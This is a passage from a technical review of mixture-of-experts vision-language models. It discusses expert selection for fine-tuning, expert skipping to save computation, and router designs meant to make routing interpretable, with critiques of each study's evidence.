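But more balanced routing doesn't necessarily improve a model. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) studied a small model with seven experts that processes text, speech and motion-capture data. Its router used only one or two experts heavily. Letting the modalities influence one another spread the work more evenly but did not improve accuracy.

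### Training only the relevant experts

Marsili and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on mathematics, medicine and remote sensing, one after the other. They chose which experts to train using the labels that ExpertLens had assigned from router weights. At each stage, they trained the experts with the matching label, along with the routers, the attention projections and the output matrix, and froze the other experts and the vision encoder. This updated 21.7% to 47.0% of the model's parameters.

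The experiment used 4,000 examples per subject and repeated the training with three random seeds. The table shows accuracy on each subject at the end of that subject's stage. LoRA is a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights.

| What was trained | Mathematics | Medicine | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 63.8 | 53.6 | 51.6 |
| ExpertLens selection | 64.6 | 53.7 | 51.9 |
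| Same number of random experts | 60.8 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| LoRA | 55.8 | 52.0 | 49.4 |

Training the selected experts worked about as well as training the whole model and was 4.0 times as fast on average, though only 1.53 times as fast in Kimi-VL. The speed-up is no evidence for the labels, because training the same number of random experts should save a similar amount of work. Accuracy is better evidence. Training the selected experts beat training random ones by 3.8 points in mathematics, 1.7 in medicine and 0.6 in remote sensing. In Kimi-VL, the average lead after all three stages was 3.0 points.

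In a further control, Marsili and colleagues drew random experts only from those that ExpertLens had not selected. These did as well as the selected experts in mathematics, but worse in medicine and remote sensing. The mathematics result is hard to reconcile with the first control, which drew experts at random from the whole model. ExpertLens labels 45% of all experts as mathematical, so that draw should be a nearly even mixture of selected and unselected experts. It is unclear why the mixture reached only 61% when each group reached about 64% by itself. The mathematics result is therefore weak evidence about whether the labels are right, and the case for them rests on the smaller leads in the other two subjects.

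Marsili and colleagues also selected experts directly from routing records. After all three stages, the average score was 56.0 with the experts each subject used most, 56.9 with those it used more than the other subjects did, and 56.5 with ExpertLens. Selecting experts from routing records therefore works about as well as selecting them by the labels, but it requires examples of the subject.

It is also unclear how much the selected experts contribute. When Marsili and colleagues trained only those experts, the model scored 52.2 in mathematics. Also training the routers raised the score to 63.4, and adding the attention projections and output matrix raised it to 66.1. They report no run that trained only these shared parts, which would show how much of the improvement depends on the experts.

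### Skipping experts to save computation

Expert skipping reduces the number of experts that process a token after the router has made its selection. In MoDES, Huang and colleagues score each selected expert i in layer l as

sᵢ = αₗ πᵢ

where πᵢ is the router's probability for the expert and αₗ is the importance of the layer. They measure αₗ in advance by skipping all of that layer's experts and recording how much the model's output probabilities change. The model then skips any expert whose score is below a threshold, with one threshold for image tokens and another for text tokens. A search on 1,024 sample questions finds the pair of thresholds that changes the output least for a given amount of skipping.

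Suppose an expert has a routing probability of 0.3 in two layers, an early one with an importance of 0.08 and a late one with an importance of 0.01. Multiplying probability by importance gives scores of 0.024 and 0.003. With thresholds of 0.01 for images and 0.002 for text, an image token would use the expert only in the early layer, while a text token would use it in both.

When MoDES skipped 88% of the selected experts in Qwen3-VL, the model kept 97.3% of its original performance across 13 image and video benchmarks. It kept only 60.1% when every token used just its top expert, which takes about the same number of expert computations. Chart performance again fell more than average, with the ChartQA score dropping from 85.1 to 78.8. The model processed prompts about twice as fast but wrote answers only about 1.25 times as fast. The speedup was smaller for answers because they contain only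 text tokens, for which MoDES skips fewer experts, and because writing them depends more on memory speed.

The next table shows what each part of the method adds in Kimi-VL with 83% of the selected experts skipped.

| Skipping rule | ChartQA | MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| No skipping | 89.5 | 83.2 |
| Routing probability, one threshold | 76.7 | 65.5 |
| With layer importance | 79.3 | 75.2 |
| With separate image and text thresholds | 82.9 | 79.4 |
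| With both | 84.2 | 81.4 |

Routing probability alone is a poor guide to which experts the model can skip. The improvements come from measuring how the output changes without certain experts, which is a kind of lesion. This supports Ge and colleagues' advice to choose which experts to skip based on lesions rather than routing maps.

Huang and colleagues include no control that skips the same number of experts for each modality and layer but chooses them at random, so it remains unknown how much the routing probabilities help in choosing experts within each layer. In the FastMMoE tests, choosing four experts at random for each image token lowered InternVL3.5's score by only one point. The router's ranking may matter more when a token keeps only one or two experts.

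### Does a useful intervention explain the errors?

The boost shows that certain experts can improve answers to mathematical problems. It doesn't show that the model failed because it used them too little, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it.

The MathVerse results give a reason to doubt that boosting the domain experts works by undoing a distraction that images cause. Qwen3-VL scored higher on the image version (69.3%) than on the text version (67.3%), yet the boost still raised the image score by 1.9 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the text version leaves out some of the information in the figures, but the boost may help with mathematics in general. Xu and colleagues don't report its effect on problems given as text. If the boost helped equally on those problems, routing distraction would not be needed to explain the gains.

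A stronger test would try to produce the errors instead of correcting them. Researchers could take problems that Qwen3-VL solves as text and lower its use of the mathematics experts to its level when the same problems are shown as images. If routing distraction causes the errors, the model should then fail on the same problems it gets wrong as images, and make similar mistakes.

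## Can a router be designed to be readable?

Ordinary routers learn to improve prediction and spread work across the experts, and nothing in their training rewards choices people can understand. Some researchers have redesigned the router, the experts or the training to make routing more readable. Their direct comparisons suggest that the experts and the training affect readability more than the type of router does, though most of the models are small and process only text.

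### Fixed rules and human labels

Fixed routing by modality, as in VLMo and BEiT-3, is perfectly readable because each token is assigned to an expert according to whether it came from an image or from text. But the user already knows which it was, and so learns nothing new from the routing. A photograph of a dog and a photograph of a bus produce the same routing record. Even SMoES, which uses graded scores, sorts tokens only by how visual or textual they are.

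A rule based on subject matter would be more informative, but it can make the model worse. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) trained small networks to compress and redraw sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. The reconstruction error was 16.6 when the router followed these five labels and 15.7 when it learned its own groups with seven experts, although the two extra experts may explain part of the improvement.

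The learned groups mostly matched the labels, but they also depended on appearance. Cats that looked like faces went to the face expert, and in a model with 23 experts, pencils at different angles went to different experts. These groups work better than the labels for redrawing images, but they are harder to name.

A router can also choose among components that already have names. In *Mixture of Cognitive Experts in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a language model reads short descriptions of whole vision systems, such as one for reading text and one for detecting objects, and outputs the letters assigned to the ones it selects. The choice is easy to read because developers built each system for a stated purpose. But the choice doesn't show why the language model made it, or what happens inside the selected systems.

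### Routing by clusters of tokens

Hua, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Input Domain Aware MoE*, separate the router's training from the task. Their vision-language model has four experts per layer and k = 2, and it routes each token as follows:

1. A small network compresses the token's hidden state into 32 numbers, z.
2. A Gaussian mixture model describes the compressed tokens as a set of clusters. Each cluster c has a centre μ_c, a spread Σ_c and a share of the tokens π_c. Sixteen clusters belong to each expert.
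3. The router computes the probability that the token belongs to each cluster:

   P(c | z) = π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c) ÷ Σⱼ πⱼ N(z; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

   where N is the density of the normal distribution.
4. The token goes to the expert that owns the most probable cluster. A second, independent mixture selects the second expert.

Suppose z is a single number and two equally common clusters have centres at 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A token at 1 belongs to the first cluster with 98% probability. Training moves the clusters to fit the tokens. Errors in the model's answers affect the clusters only indirectly, by changing the hidden states that the router sorts into clusters.

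The new model's routing is more decisive than that of MoE-LLaVA, which has an ordinary router. With four experts, entropy can be at most 2 bits. It was typically 1.96 to 1.98 bits in MoE-LLaVA and 1.20 to 1.23 in the new model. The MoE-LLaVA figures correspond to probabilities like 30%, 28%, 22% and 20%. However, a router that assigned tokens by a random code could be just as decisive. Hua and colleagues did not test whether the tokens in a cluster share anything a person could describe.

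The best-performing version is harder to interpret than the simplest one. With one cluster per expert in each mixture, a single centre and spread would summarise what the expert receives. But accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their photographs, was 38.6% with one cluster and 43.1% with sixteen. The sixteen clusters can be unrelated, so recording clusters might be more useful than recording experts.

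### Cosine similarity and semantic anchors

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give each expert a learned vector called a semantic anchor. The router scores expert i by the angle between its anchor aᵢ and the token's hidden state h:

score = τ (h · aᵢ) ÷ (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖)

where τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the router distinguishes between experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that this makes every decision traceable to a similarity, whereas an ordinary router's weights are opaque.

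Cosine routing is similar to ordinary routing, which also compares the hidden state with one vector per expert. Dividing by ‖h‖ scales every expert's score equally, so only dividing by the anchor's length can change the ranking. Suppose two experts have the vectors (3, 0) and (1, 1), and a token's hidden state is (1, 1). The dot products are 3 and 2, so an ordinary router ranks expert 1 first. The cosine similarities are 0.71 and 1, so a cosine router ranks expert 2 first. Cosine routing removes the advantage that longer vectors get from their length, but people can inspect the vectors in both routers, as ExpertLens does with ordinary ones.

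Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the two routers in text models with four layers of 256 experts, using three random seeds. They measured each expert's coherence as the average similarity of its 20 main tokens, computed with a separate language model. They also varied the training schedule, starting with either one or two experts per token before moving to four.

| Training schedule | Cosine router | Ordinary router |
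|---|---|---|
| One expert per token, then four | 0.362 | 0.361 |
| Two experts per token, then four | 0.326 | 0.325 |

Changing the schedule had a much larger effect than changing the router. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that specialisation is driven by the training recipe, which includes a balancing penalty that keeps each expert's use between a minimum and a maximum.

The finding that the router makes little difference has further support. Three language models rated the coherence of nearly all the experts in one pair of models on a ten-point scale. The average ratings for the two models differed by only 0.12 to 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant. The evidence for the recipe is weaker, because the raters did not compare training schedules and a closely related automatic measure explained less than 2% of the variation in their ratings.

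According to the raters, 44% to 54% of the experts specialised in syntax, such as punctuation, suffixes and function words, and only 18% to 37% in topics. Cosine routing's one small advantage was that, in the last layer, it sent 46.9% of the fragments of a long word to the same expert, compared with 44.3% under ordinary routing.

In the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews", the first layer sends "film" to an expert for "film" and "movie", and "December" mainly to one for months. But "positive" goes mainly to an expert whose top tokens are "is", "Bell" and "Mah". This choice can be traced to a similarity score, but not to a reason that a person would recognise.

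### Experts with a single neuron

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes a later model by the same two researchers, with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. The router projects each token into a space of 64 dimensions and compares its direction with a learned centroid for each expert. The experts themselves are as small as possible. Each has rank one, meaning that it reads one direction w and writes one direction u:

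E(h) = u φ(w · h)

where φ is an activation function. Since w · h is a single number, the expert always adds a multiple of the same vector to the hidden state. It is in effect one neuron with its own entry in the router.

To label the experts, the researchers multiplied each u by the model's output matrix and read the ten words with the highest scores. One expert's top words included "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another's were the names of European capitals. About 15% of the experts had top words from a single category. Another 8% turned one kind of input into another kind of output, such as verb stems into suffixes, and 12% handled very common tokens and fragments. The remaining 65% were moderately polysemantic. In the abstract, the researchers call all of these experts "monosemantic by construction", but a single output direction can still give high scores to several unrelated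 groups of words.

The researchers also tested the labels by intervention. Moving tokens towards the centroid of an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts, which shows that the expert's effect survives the later layers. Because the label came from the expert's output, the test doesn't show that the router normally selects the expert when time words are appropriate.

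Blocking one expert tests normal use more directly. It lowered the probability of time words by 34% and of place words by 23%, but had almost no effect for number words or discourse connectives. Blocking random experts had no effect, but that control is weak because each token uses at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random expert would rarely have been active. A better control would have blocked other experts that the router had selected for the same prompts.

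Steering also worked with an ordinary linear router, where it raised the probability of place words by up to 293%. The researchers argue that only cosine routing lets people find the right experts from the centroids, without running example prompts. But their word labels come from the experts' output vectors, which models with linear routers also have, so the readable part here is mainly the expert rather than the router.

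### Sparse activity inside larger experts

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) presents MoE-X, a model that keeps experts with many neurons but is designed to activate fewer of them at once. Its experts use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Its router estimates how many neurons each expert would activate and favors those with the lowest estimates.

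The router avoids running every expert by modeling the values that enter an expert's ReLU as normally distributed, with mean m and standard deviation s. The expected share of active neurons is then Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m/s is −1 for one expert and 0 for another, and each has 2,048 neurons, the estimates are about 325 and 1,024 active neurons, and the router ranks the first expert higher. This rule is clear, but it does not indicate the token's subject.

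Yang and colleagues measured interpretability in models trained on written chess games, because the true board position is always known. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each board property, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the position. They tested the two changes separately, comparing ReLU with GELU, a smoother function that rarely gives exactly zero.

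| Activation in experts | Router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Ordinary | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | Prefers sparse experts | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | Ordinary | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| ReLU | Prefers sparse experts | 0.428 | 0.840 |

ReLU accounts for most of the gain in reconstruction. The new router adds about 0.01, and coverage barely changes. In a dense model, however, ReLU lowered coverage from 0.356 to 0.312 and reconstruction from 0.608 to 0.581. Its benefit may therefore depend on having experts, though Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs of this comparison.

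Yang and colleagues also tested two versions of Monet, which Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) designed to make experts monosemantic. Each layer has 262,144 experts, formed by pairing halves from two sets of 512. Both versions scored below the dense chess model. Yang and colleagues suspect that sharing halves prevents the experts from working independently.

Park and colleagues' examples also show that labels can be approximate. They label one expert "Chemical Compounds", but the inputs it responds to most include the letter F in "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which seem to be nutritional products.

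### A ledger of earlier influences

Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, try to make the history of a decision readable. Each token carries an extra list of 128 numbers that only the routers can read. Every expert layer adds a change Δsₗ to this list. When the router in a later layer L compares experts a and b, the list's contribution to the difference in their scores is

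Σₗ (wₐ − w_b) · Δsₗ

where wₐ and w_b are the router's weights for the list, and the sum runs over all earlier layers. Javat and Kazakov call these terms a routing ledger. If layer 2 contributes 0.9, layer 5 contributes 0.5 and layer 9 contributes −0.2, the list favours expert a by exactly 1.2.

The routers rely heavily on the list. Removing its contribution changed the selected pair of experts in 88% of decisions in one family of text models and 70% in another. More than 90% of the list's total contribution, measured in absolute value, came from layers before the most recent one, so a record that covered only one layer at a time would miss most of this history.

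The ledger exactly records the list's contribution to each decision but omits the effect of the ordinary hidden state. Javat and Kazakov describe it as a record of provenance rather than a complete causal explanation, and don't claim that the 128 numbers or the experts have meanings people can name. A user could see that layer 2 favoured expert a but not what layer 2 had detected.

### Evidence at the scale of current models

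*CoGR-MoE* (Zeng, Lu and Wang, 2026) is the test closest to current scale. It fine-tunes Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and two older models on multiple-choice questions about images. Before training, a language model describes what should and should not be visible in the image if each answer is correct. During training, the cues for the right answer shift the router's scores, and a second router learns to reproduce the shifted scores without the cues. People can therefore use the cues to influence how experts specialise through the training objective.

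Accuracy improved, but the evidence for readability is weak. Heatmaps from MoE-LLaVA show more concentrated routing for each type of question, but they don't establish what the favoured experts do. A separate score measures how closely the experts' combined output matches the cues for the correct answer. Training already rewards this match, so a high score partly reflects the training target. Zeng and colleagues report this score for a model based on LLaVA-1.5-7B, not for Qwen3-VL.

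The table compares the sizes of the models and what the designs cost in quality. Lower perplexity is better.

| Design | Largest model in the comparison | Tested on images | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | About 2 billion active parameters | Yes | Better than MoE-LLaVA on 7 of 8 benchmarks, 1.9 points worse on GQA |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | 295 million stored | No | Perplexity 12.57 against 12.45 with one schedule, 12.52 against 12.57 with the other |
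| *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* | 84 million stored | No | Perplexity 33.9 to 34.6, against 32.8 with a linear router |
| Yang and colleagues | 8 experts based on a 354-million-parameter model, 555 million active | No | Perplexity on web text 14.8 against 15.4 for a Switch model, but 19.4 against 18.4 at the smaller size |
| Park and colleagues | 4.1 billion stored | Not in this comparison | Average score 51.1 against 52.0 for a dense model |
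| Javat and Kazakov | 1.4 billion stored | No | Perplexity 0.2% higher in one family, 0.1% lower in the other |
| Zeng and colleagues | 30 billion stored | Yes | 2.2 points above the next-best method on MRAG-Bench |

The performance losses are mostly small, so they aren't the main obstacle to using these designs. Limited testing is a bigger problem. The most direct tests of what experts do used models with fewer than a billion active parameters, trained on text or chess. Hua et al. and Zeng et al. worked with images, but neither tested whether a written description of an expert predicts which new image tokens it will receive.

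This check wouldn't require training a large model from scratch, because Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on only 15,000 questions. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of Qwen3-VL on the same questions, one with the cues and one without, and describe the experts in both. If the descriptions predicted routing on unseen images better in the copy trained with cues, the cues would have made its routing more readable.
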